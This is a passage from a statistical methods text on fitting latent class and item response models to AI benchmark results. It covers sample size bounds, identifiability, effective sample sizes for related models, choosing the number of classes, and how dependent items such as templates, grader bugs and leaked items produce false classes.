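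| Classes (r) | Items (2r − 1) | Gap between neighboring classes | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 90 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.29 | 142,000 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.22 | 6.1 million |

Each N is 25 divided by a measure of the distance between the two distributions of total scores. This measure is the squared difference in the share of models at each score, divided by that share and summed over all scores. For four classes it is 0.000176. Each additional class multiplies the number of models required by about 40, partly because the classes also have to be closer together.

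Gordon and colleagues prove general bounds. Let $\zeta$ be the smallest difference between any two classes' pass probabilities on a separated item, $\pi_{\min}$ the proportion of the rarest class, and $\varepsilon$ the error that the analyst will accept in every parameter. With 2r − 1 separated items, a sample of size

$$N = \left(\frac{1}{\zeta}\right)^{O(r)} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}\right)^{O(1)} \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

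is enough. The notation O(r) stands for at most some constant times r, and the theorem does not give the constant. Their lower bound is $(1/(r\zeta))^{\Omega(r)}/\varepsilon$, where $\Omega(r)$ stands for at least some constant times r. The exponents of the two bounds grow at the same rate when $\zeta$ is well below 1/r, so exponential growth in the number of classes is unavoidable in the worst case.

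To prove the lower bound, Gordon and colleagues use identical items, give the classes pass probabilities of 0, $\zeta$, $2\zeta$ and so on, and change only the class proportions. In a small example, three equal classes have pass probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the middle class shrinks from 33% to 13% of models and the other two grow equally to make up the difference, every item's pass rate stays at 10%, and the share of models that pass any two given items rises only from 1.67% to 1.87%.

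An evaluator can't calculate N by putting $\zeta$ and r into the formula, because the constant in the exponent is unknown. With $\zeta = 0.1$ and three classes, an exponent of r gives a factor of a thousand, while 4r gives a trillion. An evaluator also can't use the lower bound to dismiss a particular benchmark. The bound establishes only that some difficult sets of classes exist, and its proof covers only $\zeta \le 1/(8r)$, which for four classes means differences of about 0.03 or less. The bounds describe how the requirement grows, and an evaluator who wants a number has to calculate or simulate it for the classes in question.

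The growth rate was uncertain until recently. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues proved a bound with an exponent proportional to $r^2 \log r$, but it required 3r − 3 separated items. With the minimum of 2r − 1 items, their exponent was proportional to $r^3$. Doubling the number of classes squares the factor $(1/\zeta)^{O(r)}$ in the newer bound, but raises the corresponding factor in the $r^2 \log r$ bound to more than its fourth power. The improvement came from a better analysis of the same problem, so the older bound had overstated its difficulty.

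### The rarest class

The factor $1/\pi_{\min}$ reflects how few members of a small class end up in the sample. If 2% of AI models belong to a class that can carry out a dangerous task, a random sample of 134 models will contain fewer than three of them on average and has a 7% chance of containing none. An evaluator who wants 50 members of that class has to test about 2,500 models.

Inferring the classes from the passes and fails takes more models. In the three-item example with pass probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, suppose the stronger class makes up 2% of the population instead of 30%. It then takes about 10,000 models for the third moment to reach five standard errors, and about 200 of them would belong to the stronger class. Adding more ordinary models is an inefficient way to learn about an unusual capability, so it is better to seek out models that are likely to have it. The class proportion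 in such a sample no longer describes the original population, but the pass probabilities still can.

### Reproducing the data and recovering the classes

A fitted model can predict the results well even when the sample is far too small to get its classes right. In the earlier example of two four-class accounts on seven items, the share of models with any given number of passes differs between the accounts by at most 0.33 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000, the sampling error of the most common scores is about 1.2 points, so either account would look like an excellent fit.

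If the evaluator only wants to forecast how often models from the same population will produce each response pattern, either account is good enough. Gordon and colleagues point out that algorithms for this purpose can succeed even when the classes are not identifiable. When the classes are identifiable, parameters that reproduce the data closely enough must also be accurate, but if the classes differ only slightly, the pattern probabilities may have to match to many decimal places.

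### Why more items reduce the requirement

The examples above use as few items as possible. Ten items form 120 triples, each with its own third moment. If all ten have pass probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two classes, averaging these moments reduces the number of models needed from 850,000 to about 13,000.

With 100 such items, members of the stronger class pass 60 on average and members of the weaker class pass 40, with a standard deviation of about 5 in each class. A cutoff at 50 passes therefore misclassifies only about 2% of models, and a few hundred models are enough to estimate the class proportion to within about five percentage points. This calculation assumes the items are conditionally independent. A set of 100 near copies of one problem, with shared quirks, would provide much less information.

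Adding items also reduces precision only slightly. Under the bounds of Gordon and colleagues, once 2r − 1 separated items are available, estimating the pass probabilities of all J items raises the required N only by a factor of log J.

Varied items also help, because they reach rank r in smaller groups than the identical items in the worst cases above. The algorithm of Gordon and colleagues needs one separated item and two groups of items whose tables are far from losing rank. If the items are varied, as few as $2\log_2 r + 1$ items may be enough. The sample size grows exponentially with the number of items the algorithm uses, so with that few items it grows only as a power of r. Gordon and colleagues therefore suggest that typical cases may need far fewer samples than the worst case.

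In *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions*, Jain and Oh (2013) prove that their method needs a sample that grows only polynomially with the number of classes and items, provided that every class has a positive proportion and the table of pass probabilities has a bounded condition number. The condition number is the ratio of the table's largest singular value to its smallest, and it is large when one class's pass probabilities are nearly a weighted sum of the others'. Identical items don't meet the condition number requirement when there are three or more classes. An evaluator with several hundred varied items can reasonably hope to meet it, but should check the condition number on the fitted classes.

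### Simulation studies

Statisticians usually study moderate sample sizes by choosing the true classes, simulating data from them and checking whether the software recovers them. Wurpts and Geiser (2014), in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, did this for two and three classes, with 4 to 12 pass-fail items and samples from 70 to 2,000. High and low pass probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 for the best items, 0.8 and 0.2 for moderate ones, and 0.7 and 0.3 for the weakest. Some designs also included a covariate, a measured characteristic that predicts class membership. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of the 1,428 combinations.

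Samples of 70 failed in almost every condition, either because the software found no stable solution or because the classes it found were too unlike the true ones. Wurpts and Geiser dropped that sample size altogether. The next table shows when the average error was generally below 10% of the true value.

| Quantity | Conditions for an error below 10% |
|---|---|
| Class proportions | At least 300 respondents and 6 items, of moderate or high quality |
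| High pass probabilities | High-quality items and most moderate ones; with weak items, at least 500 respondents |
| Low pass probabilities | 2,000 respondents and at least 6 items |

The low pass probabilities look worse partly because the error is measured relative to the true value, so an estimate of 0.12 is 20% off when the true value is 0.1.

Item quality mattered more than sample size for obtaining recognizable classes. In some designs with weak items, about three quarters of the solutions were too far from the true classes to be matched to them. In the two-class designs, the odds ratio for avoiding this outcome was 11.2 for better items and 1.1 for larger samples. *Power analysis for the bootstrap likelihood ratio test* likewise reports that the sample size needed to test for the number of classes depends mainly on class separation.

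Designs with four or five items did very badly, and the error in low pass probabilities was often near 100%. Wurpts and Geiser suspected that the class profiles they had chosen were the cause, and the number of separated items supports this. In their two-class designs, both classes pass about half of the items at the same high rate. With four or five items, only items 3 and 4 distinguish the classes, and two separated items cannot identify two classes at any sample size. In the five-item, three-class design, the two larger classes also differ only on items 3 and 4. In both series, this problem remains until the sixth item is added.

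This also explains why a strong covariate compensated for having few items. A covariate related to the items only through class membership acts as another separated item. For AI models, training compute might work as such a covariate, but only if it doesn't affect results within a class, which is doubtful.

*A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* reports that simulation studies recommend using more than five items where possible, and adds that item quality also matters. For a benchmark, a better rule is to count only the items that separate the classes.

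The sample sizes in the table are probably optimistic. Wurpts and Geiser gave the software the correct number of classes, started it from the true parameter values, and replaced data sets that produced unusable solutions. They also warn that their results may not apply when there are more than three classes or when classes are much smaller.

For skill profiles, Sen and Cohen (2021), in *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Diagnostic Classification Models*, simulated 50 to 5,000 examinees taking tests of 12, 24 or 36 items that measured three or five attributes. Even the 12-item Q-matrices meet the three conditions for the DINA model, so that model's errors come from limited data, not from a failure of identification. Item parameter estimates were more precise with larger samples and longer tests, and less precise with five attributes than with three. With five attributes and 12 items, the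 DINA model has 55 free parameters (24 slip and guess rates and 31 profile proportions), more than the 50 examinees in the smallest sample. Recovery was better for the DINA and DINO models than for models with more parameters per item. Sen and Cohen also cite a review in which 61% of studies using skill-profile models had more than 1,000 respondents.

### How many independent models there are

Few AI data sets are that large. Even the Measurement Data Bank covers only 781 systems. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model further reduce the independent evidence.

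A rough correction uses the same formula as for correlated ratings of one answer. If N models fall into families of m models each, and $\rho$ is the correlation in class membership between relatives, the estimate of a class proportion is as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For 1,000 models in 20 families of 50:

| Correlation between relatives ($\rho$) | Effective number of models |
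|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 39 |
| 1 | 20 |

Unequal family sizes reduce the effective number of models further. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 entries descend from one base model and always share its class, while the other 500 are unrelated. The estimated proportion of entries in a class is then about as precise as an estimate from four independent models, because half of it depends on a single family. Counting each family once raises the effective number to 501, but the result is then a proportion of families rather than of entries.

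Related models can still help estimate a class's pass probabilities. If their results are independent once their class is known, 50 relatives provide 50 separate observations of how that class performs on each item. But a fine-tuned model may inherit its base model's particular mistakes. The 50 models' results can then be nearly identical, and the analyst may mistake the family for a separate capability class with pass probabilities close to 0 or 1.

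An evaluator can test for dependence between related models by comparing how often they give the same results with how often unrelated members of the same fitted class do. On 12 items with pass probabilities of one half, two unrelated members would agree on every item in only one of 4,096 pairs. The evaluator can account for dependence in the standard errors by resampling whole families instead of single models and refitting the classes each time. If dropping one family makes a class disappear, the evidence for that class comes from one family, even if that family includes many models.

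### Signs of weak identification

The easiest check for weak identification is to run the software from many different starting values. *Disentangling food addiction–related symptom profiles in anorexia nervosa* (2026), a clinical application of latent class analysis, used ten random starts and kept the best-fitting solution. This is a sensible way to avoid inferior solutions, but an evaluator should also compare the other solutions with the best one, after renumbering their classes to match. If a different solution has nearly the same likelihood, the data do not distinguish between the two, whereas a much lower likelihood means only that the search failed on that run. For the two four-class accounts on seven items, the expected difference in log-likelihood with 1,000 models is only 0.09, far too small to favor either.

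Another warning sign is a boundary estimate, a pass probability that the software estimates as exactly 0 or 1. Standard errors are not available for these estimates. They can come from a poorly identified model, but also from chance in a small class. If a class has ten members and a true pass probability of 0.9, all ten will pass with probability 0.35. Wurpts and Geiser found boundary estimates more often with few items, but many designs that produced them showed no other problem. A few boundary estimates are therefore not enough reason to reject a solution, and an estimate of 0 doesn't prove that a class can never do the task.

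The information matrix gives a more direct check. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their estimates, and the standard errors come from its inverse. If an eigenvalue is close to zero, the parameters can change together along the corresponding eigenvector with almost no loss of fit, so that eigenvector shows which parameters are poorly determined. In the three-item example with a difference of 0.2, the analyst can raise the class proportion and adjust the pass probabilities so that every pass rate and covariance stays the same. Only the tiny third moment changes, so the likelihood barely changes. Software often checks only whether an eigenvalue falls below a fixed threshold, and Wurpts and Geiser suspect that some of their solutions passed such a test while close to unidentified. The matrix also describes the likelihood only near one solution,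 so it cannot show whether a distant solution fits equally well.

Wurpts and Geiser advise researchers who are unsure about their sample size to run their own simulation. For a benchmark, the evaluator generates many data sets from the fitted classes, using the same items and the effective number of models rather than the number of rows, and refits the classes to each data set from random starts. If the refitted class proportions and pass probabilities vary too widely to support the intended claim, the evaluator needs better items or more independent models before making it.

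## Choosing the number of classes and testing them against a continuous ability

The guarantees about items and sample sizes all assume that the number of classes, r, is known, but in practice an analyst has to choose r from the same pass-fail data. The theorem on separated items rules out only alternative models with r or fewer classes, so a model with more classes may fit just as well. So may a model with no classes, in which ability varies continuously across AI systems.

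### Why a better fit proves little

One class per row can match any table of results, just as one class per response pattern can match any pattern probabilities. Suppose no two of the 134 coding agents tested on SWE-bench Verified have the same row. If each agent has its own class, with a share of 1/134 and pass probabilities of 0 or 1 that copy its row, then every observed row has probability 1/134, and no model can make the whole table more probable. But any new row would have probability zero, so the model is useless for predicting the results of a 135th agent.

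Adding a class never lowers the best attainable likelihood, because the analyst can give the new class a share of zero. A claim that there are r classes is therefore testable only if r is small enough for some possible data to contradict it.

### Penalties, bootstrap tests and held-out data

Information criteria charge a model for each parameter. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the two most common ones, the Akaike and Bayesian criteria:

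$$\text{AIC} = 2d - 2\ln \hat L, \qquad \text{BIC} = d\ln N - 2\ln \hat L.$$

Here d is the number of parameters and $\hat L$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach. The analyst fits one class, then two, then three, and keeps the model with the lowest AIC or BIC. Each new class adds J + 1 parameters. With 500 items and 134 agents, a new class must raise the log-likelihood by more than 501 to lower AIC, and by more than about 1,227 to lower BIC.

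BIC can miss real classes when few models have been tested. Suppose that there are two classes of equal size, and that models in one class pass each of ten items with probability 0.6 and models in the other with probability 0.4. The correct two-class model then improves on the log-likelihood of a one-class model by about 0.03 per tested model. With 134 tested models, the total gain is about 4, plus a few units that any extra class would add by chance. BIC requires a gain of 27 to prefer two classes, and it would not usually select them until more than a thousand models had been tested.

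Near copies of models cause the opposite error. Suppose an extra class raises the log-likelihood by 5 for 134 models tested on 12 items. BIC favors the extra class only if the gain exceeds about 32, so it rejects the class. If the leaderboard lists each model ten times, the gain rises to 50 but the threshold rises only to about 47, so BIC favors the extra class.

The bootstrap likelihood-ratio test compares r classes with r + 1. The analyst fits both models, records how much the extra class improves the fit, and simulates many data sets from the fitted r-class model. Refitting both models to each simulated data set shows how large an improvement chance alone produces. Simulation is necessary because the usual chi-squared reference distribution does not apply when the extra class has a share of zero, since its pass probabilities then have no effect on the data.

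Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén compared these methods in a 2007 simulation study, with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000. BIC was the best of the information criteria, and the bootstrap test was the most consistent method overall. AIC tended to choose too many classes. But all the simulated populations contained classes, so the results do not show how the methods behave when there are none.

Held-out prediction can also compare latent class models with other kinds of statistical models, by fitting each to part of the data and checking the probabilities it gives to the rest. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the standard measures of fit. When the data come from AI models, whole model families should be held out together, because otherwise the answers of a fine-tuned copy in the training data reveal those of its held-out relative.

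### Ability as a continuous scale

Item response theory places each test-taker on a continuous scale of ability, $\theta$, and gives each item a curve along which the pass probability rises with ability. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, apply several such models to language models. One of them is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

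$$p_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-\beta_j)}}.$$

This is the Rasch model with a discrimination $a_j$ added for each item, which sets how steeply the pass probability rises with ability. As ability goes from one unit below the item's difficulty to one unit above it, the pass probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 if $a_j$ is 1, and from 0.05 to 0.95 if $a_j$ is 3.

When every ability and every difficulty are estimated together, the estimates do not converge on the true values as the sample grows, because each new test-taker adds another unknown (*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, 2024). The analyst can instead assume that abilities follow a normal distribution. In the Rasch model, conditional maximum likelihood avoids any assumption about their distribution by comparing only test-takers with the same total score.

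### When classes imitate a scale

Total scores also explain why a few classes can stand in for a continuous ability. In the Rasch model, write $t = e^{\theta}$ and $b_j = e^{-\beta_j}$, so that the odds of passing item j are $t\,b_j$. A pattern x with s passes then has probability

$$P(x \mid t) = \frac{t^{s}\prod_j b_j^{x_j}}{\prod_j (1+t\,b_j)}.$$

Averaging over the population gives

$$P(x) = m_s\prod_j b_j^{x_j},$$

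where $m_s$ is the average of $t^s/\prod_j(1+t\,b_j)$. Whatever its shape, the ability distribution affects the data only through the J + 1 numbers $m_0, \ldots, m_J$. Because the pattern probabilities sum to 1, only J of these are free. *Strong Gaussian approximation of the mixture Rasch model* (2016) uses the same fact to reduce a whole data set to the number of passes on each item and the number of test-takers with each total.

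Now replace the continuous distribution with r classes located at points on the scale. They have r ability levels and r − 1 free shares, or 2r − 1 adjustable numbers. That is at least J when

$$r \ge \frac{J+1}{2}.$$

By this count, about half as many classes as items should be enough, and classical results on moments confirm it. Follmann (1988) proved in *Consistent Estimation in the Rasch Model based on Nonparametric Margins* that, for J items, any bounded ability distribution is equivalent to one with at most (J + 2)/2 values. In 1991 Lindsay, Clogg and Grego proved that, once the number of classes r reaches (J + 1)/2, the probability that the class model gives the same estimates of item difficulty as conditional maximum likelihood approaches 1 as the sample grows.

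The result has several conditions:

- One ability accounts for all the items, and every item has the same discrimination.
- Items are independent among test-takers of equal ability.
- The classes lie on the scale, so the log-odds that class c passes item j are $\theta_c - \beta_j$.
- For a perfect fit to a sample, some ability distribution must be able to produce the observed totals.

Because of the last condition, Formann reports in *Linear Logistic Latent Class Analysis and the Rasch Model* a perfect fit to the observed totals only "in most cases". For example, if three items are equally hard, at most four ninths of test-takers can be expected to pass exactly two, whatever the distribution of ability.

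Three items are enough for a worked case. Let the odds of passing the easy item be twice those of the middle item, and let the odds for the hard item be half those of the middle item. Suppose that the chance of passing the middle item is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. Ability is then continuous, and there are no groups. Solving for two classes of equal size gives these pass probabilities:

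| | Easy item | Middle item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker class | 0.343 | 0.207 | 0.115 |
| Stronger class | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.657 |
| Whole population | 0.614 | 0.500 | 0.386 |

The two classes reproduce all eight pattern probabilities exactly. Under either account, 23.5% of models pass everything, 15.2% pass only the easy item and 3.8% pass only the hard one. Three items that separate the classes are also enough to identify two classes, so no other pair fits. An evaluator who concluded from this perfect and unique fit that the population contains two kinds of model would still be wrong.

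The stronger fitted class's odds of passing are 14.7 times the weaker class's on every item. Any two points on a Rasch scale have a constant odds ratio across items, so fitted classes with roughly constant odds ratios may only represent levels of a single ability. Two classes cannot lie on one such scale if each is better at different items, for example if one is better at items 1 and 2 and the other at items 3 and 4.

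The 2PL model is more flexible because its discriminations can vary to match log-odds gaps that differ from item to item. It can therefore fit any two classes if one of them does better on every item. With three classes the model becomes testable, because the gap in log-odds between the top and middle classes, divided by the gap between the middle and bottom classes, must be the same on every item. When discriminations differ, the total score no longer contains all the information about ability, so the figure of (J + 1)/2 classes does not apply.

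More items can separate the two explanations. Suppose the same population takes twenty items, each as hard as the middle one. If ability is continuous, 23.8% of models will pass between 8 and 12 items, or about 32 of 134 models. If the population consists of the two classes in the table, only 3.9% will, or about 5 models. An analyst would need 11 classes to fit the continuous case perfectly. If the number of classes needed stays small as items are added, that is evidence that the classes are real.

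Choosing r by BIC does not solve this problem. On five items like the middle one, three classes match the continuous population exactly, while the best symmetric two-class solution I can construct has a log-likelihood about 0.015 lower per model tested. BIC therefore favors two classes in small samples and three once well over a thousand models have taken the test. The bootstrap test has the same weakness because it only compares latent class models with each other.

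### How many dimensions language model scores support

Studies of language models have mostly compared different numbers of continuous dimensions, and one dimension usually dominates. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps only components that explain more variance than they would in random data of the same size, and it kept just one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor by this rule, with 75% of the variance, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

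Other studies retain more dimensions. Kearns used parallel analysis and found five factors for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight for 60 models on 44 benchmarks, but Zhu notes that it used different retention rules, which can change the count as much as the data do.

The scale of the scores also affects the first factor's share of the variance. In Kearns's data, the largest of the five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. In a statistical model that put scores on a logistic scale and let the number of parameters influence ability, two factors accounted for 41% and 36% instead. Kearns attributes the dominant factor to model size, but the logistic scale without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation increased the first factor's share.

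Even where one dimension dominates, further dimensions can improve predictions. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors explained 80.8% of the variance, against 77.1% for a simple average of scores. The factors did better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Krumdick and colleagues collected results from 65 models on more than 109,000 items, leaving explicit reasoning models out of the main analysis. Their factor analysis supported a general factor, but a statistical model with several abilities predicted accuracy on unseen tasks better than one with a single ability. After 16 items, the model with several abilities had an average error below seven percentage points on 112 held-out tasks.

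Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, compared statistical models with one and two abilities, using the responses of 1,000 open-weight language models to the 14,042 items of MMLU. Ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects. Yet when they hid 5% of the responses, the two-ability model predicted them better than the one-ability model did.

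| Study | Models | Scores | First dimension | Dimensions supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% of all variance | 1 by parallel analysis; 3 predict better |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variance | 1 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks | – | Several predict better than 1 |
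| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 benchmarks | – | 8 |
| Paquin and Jain | 1,000 | 14,042 items | – | 2, correlated at 0.965 |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some are shares of total variance and others are shares of only the variance that the scores have in common. Averaging hundreds of items into one benchmark score also removes noise, which makes a common factor look stronger than it would item by item.

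Part of the common factor reflects progress over time. If newer models are better at everything, unrelated skills will be correlated across a leaderboard that mixes old and new models. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variance in the leading factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty interval for the drop included zero. When Krakauer divided models by period, the first component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% from September 2024 onward. The later figure comes from only four models on four benchmarks, and unrelated scores could easily produce it in a sample that small.

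A dominant factor is also weaker evidence for a continuum than it may seem. With two classes, the covariance of any two items is $\pi(1-\pi)d_id_j$, as in the three-item calculation, and a single factor produces covariances of exactly this form. Suppose half of all models pass every item with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. On twelve benchmarks of 100 items each, the first component explains about 98% of the variance, even though ability takes only two values. In general, r classes produce at most r − 1 factors. Five genuine linear factors therefore require at least six classes, but a single factor is compatible with two classes, many ordered classes or a continuum.

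### Arguments for profiles and for a continuum

Discrete profiles suit discrete decisions, such as whether to give a model access to a laboratory's ordering system. They can also describe models with opposite strengths, and they require no assumption about the shape of the ability distribution. *A multidimensional latent class Rasch model* (2012) notes that the theory behind the Rasch model does not require ability to be continuous, and that a discrete distribution can have advantages.

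None of this shows that the population falls into distinct groups. The classes in that Rasch model are points on scales, so they may only be a convenient way to describe a continuum. Two continuous abilities can also explain opposite strengths. A regulator who needs a yes-or-no decision can set a cutoff on a continuous scale without assuming that there are two classes.

One reason to expect a continuum is that AI developers can vary the size and training of their models gradually. Kearns fitted smooth curves of accuracy against the number of parameters, which explained between 12% and 52% of the variance on each subtask. There is also a statistical argument. Andrich, in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis*, points out that the Rasch model assumes independence between items for each person, whereas a class model assumes it for a whole group. If members of a class differ in ability,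 the more able ones will tend to pass more items, so the items will be associated within the class.

But size leaves much of the variation unexplained, and gradual causes can still produce a clustered population. The 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain come from only 50 combinations of base family and size. Of these models, 83.5% are within a quarter of a standard deviation of being equally strong in the two groups of subjects. A minority of models tuned for reasoning are much stronger in science and mathematics. Qwen2-72B, for example, has a gap of 0.88 standard deviations. The general factor does not show whether those models form a class or lie toward one end of a second continuous ability.

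*Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data* (2013) describes a model with classes whose members also vary along a continuous trait. Such a model can account for differences in overall ability that an ordinary class model would need extra classes to represent. However, assuming the wrong distribution of ability within the classes can create spurious classes.

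### Which models to fit before reporting classes

An evaluator who wants to report three classes on 12 items should fit at least these models:

| Model | Parameters | What it means if it predicts best |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 12 | The data give no support for classes or for a common ability |
| Rasch, normal ability | 13 | Models differ in overall level, and items discriminate equally |
| Three classes on a Rasch scale | 16 | Models cluster at levels of one ability |
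| 2PL, normal ability | 24 | One continuous ability is enough, but some items measure it better |
| Two classes, each with its own Rasch scale | 27 | There are groups, and ability also varies within them |
| Two continuous abilities | 35 | Models have different strengths that vary gradually |
| Three unrestricted classes | 38 | Models fall into groups with different patterns of strength |

The evaluator should also try neighboring numbers of classes and of abilities, then compare all the models on the same held-out data. One workable method is to leave out a family of AI systems, fit every model to the other families, and give each fitted model half of the item results for each held-out system. Each model then predicts the remaining results, and the evaluator sums the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual results. The evaluator should also calculate a standard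 error across families for the difference between any two models' totals.

A continuous model can fail to converge because of the software used to fit it. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted the 2PL model to 2,211 language models on six benchmarks. The widely used package mirt failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items, while a new algorithm handled all six. Failure to converge is therefore not evidence against the continuous model, and the evaluator should try another algorithm or fewer items.

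Classes are worth reporting if they predict held-out results better than every continuous model by clearly more than the standard error, and if about the same classes reappear when the evaluator drops some items or a large family. If the hybrid model predicts best, the evaluator should also report the range of ability within each class. If a continuous model predicts as well as the classes do, the evaluator should report positions on its scale or scales. If a decision requires groups, the evaluator should then explain that they result from a chosen cutoff.

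## Checking that items are independent and mean the same for all models

Latent classes can predict held-out results better than any continuous ability and still reflect the benchmark's makeup rather than the tested models' capabilities. If a benchmark contains fifty variants of one problem, some models will solve the shared template and others won't, and the same split will appear on held-out variants. The latent class model rules this out only by assuming that items are independent within a class and that all members of a class have the same probability of passing each item, both of which an evaluator can check.

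### Why the theorems need independence

Every identifiability result used so far assumes that items are independent within a class, so their probabilities multiply. The three-item solution relies on this assumption to write each covariance as $\pi(1-\pi)d_id_j$, and Kruskal's theorem relies on it to form three independent composites. Without it, the number of classes would have no meaning, because a single class could have any distribution of response patterns and therefore fit every possible data set.

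Even mild dependence between items distorts the solution. In the earlier three-item example, 30% of models passed each item with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. Suppose items 1 and 2 also share a template, which adds 0.02 to their covariance within each class (a correlation of 0.125). The three-item formulas still fit perfectly, but they give a gap between the classes' pass probabilities of 0.66 on items 1 and 2 and 0.52 on item 3, when the true gap is 0.6 on all three. Items 1 and 2 therefore look more informative than item 3. No test on three items can reveal the error, because the model has seven parameters and the data have only seven free probabilities.

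### A false class from two near copies

Suppose there is only one class, whose members pass each of four items with probability 0.5. Items 1 and 2 are the same problem with different numbers, and 90% of models get the same result on both. Items 3 and 4 are unrelated to them and to each other. If all four items were independent, 25% of models would pass both item 1 and item 2. In fact 45% do, so one class with independent items cannot fit the data, but two such classes fit exactly:

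| | Share | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False class A | 50% | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False class B | 50% | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The false second class raises the log-likelihood by about 0.37 per tested model. With 134 models the gain is 49, and BIC favors adding the class once the gain exceeds 12. Slightly more than 20 models would usually be enough for BIC to select the false class.

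The two classes differ on only two items, which is a sign that something is wrong. Two items cannot identify two classes, so other solutions fit equally well. In one of them, four ninths of the models always pass items 1 and 2, and the rest pass each with probability 0.1. A third variant of the problem would remove this warning sign. If each model either can or cannot handle the template, three variants separate the two groups and identify them uniquely. The classes then pass the identifiability check, even though they only reflect whether a model can handle that one template.

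Multi-part tasks have a similar effect. *Domain Latent Class Models* (Bowers and Culpepper, 2023) describes a seven-question exam taken by good, medium and poor students. A student who fails the sixth question has only a 5% chance of passing the seventh, whatever their ability. An ordinary latent class model needs six classes to reproduce the results, because it has to split each kind of student by whether they passed the sixth question. Agent benchmarks whose later steps depend on earlier ones could double the number of classes a model needs in the same way.

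### Where dependence comes from

Benchmarks have several common sources of dependence, and each could produce a different kind of false class.

| Source | What a false class might consist of |
|---|---|
| Variants of one question | Models that can handle the template |
| A shared passage or data file | Models that read it correctly |
| A common grader | Models that format answers as the grader expects |
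| A common answer format | Models that favor "Yes" or a certain letter |
| Leaked items | Models that trained on them |

Errors in an answer key can make items dependent when they are repeated across variants of a problem. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that errors in older data sets reappear in benchmarks built from them, sometimes across many generated variants. A model that solves the original problem correctly is then marked wrong on all the variants.

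Graders can do the same. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, on which the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A model that habitually writes prices with decimals would lose credit on every such item. About 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, and over 90% of these had grading problems.

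Answer formats can produce extreme response patterns. On the BIG-Bench Hard task Web of Lies, Luo and colleagues found one model that passed all 122 items whose correct answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer is "No". Another model did the reverse. Their total scores are almost equal, but a latent class analysis would put them in opposite classes.

Leaks are harder to establish, but the toolkit *BenchMarker* (2026) flagged contamination in 45% of the MMLU items it examined and 38% of the items from ARC, a set of school science questions. Models trained on the same leaked items will tend to pass them together, even if the items test different skills.

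### The argument that curation breaks independence

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that the way people make benchmarks makes the items dependent. In their account, a curator samples a question and would ideally draw its phrasing at random from all the natural ways to ask it. In practice, each question gets one hand-written phrasing, and the same people or pipeline write all of them. The phrasings share a style, so their effects on a model do not cancel out across items.

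To test how much phrasing matters, they gave seven open-weight models, each with at most 7 billion parameters, eight tasks in the original wording and in 20 sampled variations per question. Accuracy on the original wording was up to 15 percentage points higher or lower than the average over the variations, depending on the model and task. On individual questions, performance typically varied by 10 to 50 points between phrasings. Some rankings also changed. On a causal judgment task, a smaller Qwen model beat the 7-billion-parameter one in the original wording but lost to it across the variations.

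This experiment measures sensitivity to wording, which is not quite the same as dependence between items. A phrasing that makes an item harder for every model only lowers the item's pass probabilities, which the latent class model allows. Independence fails if a style of phrasing helps some models in a class and hurts others across many items. The shifts differ in direction, which suggests that this happens, but seven models are too few to show it within a class.

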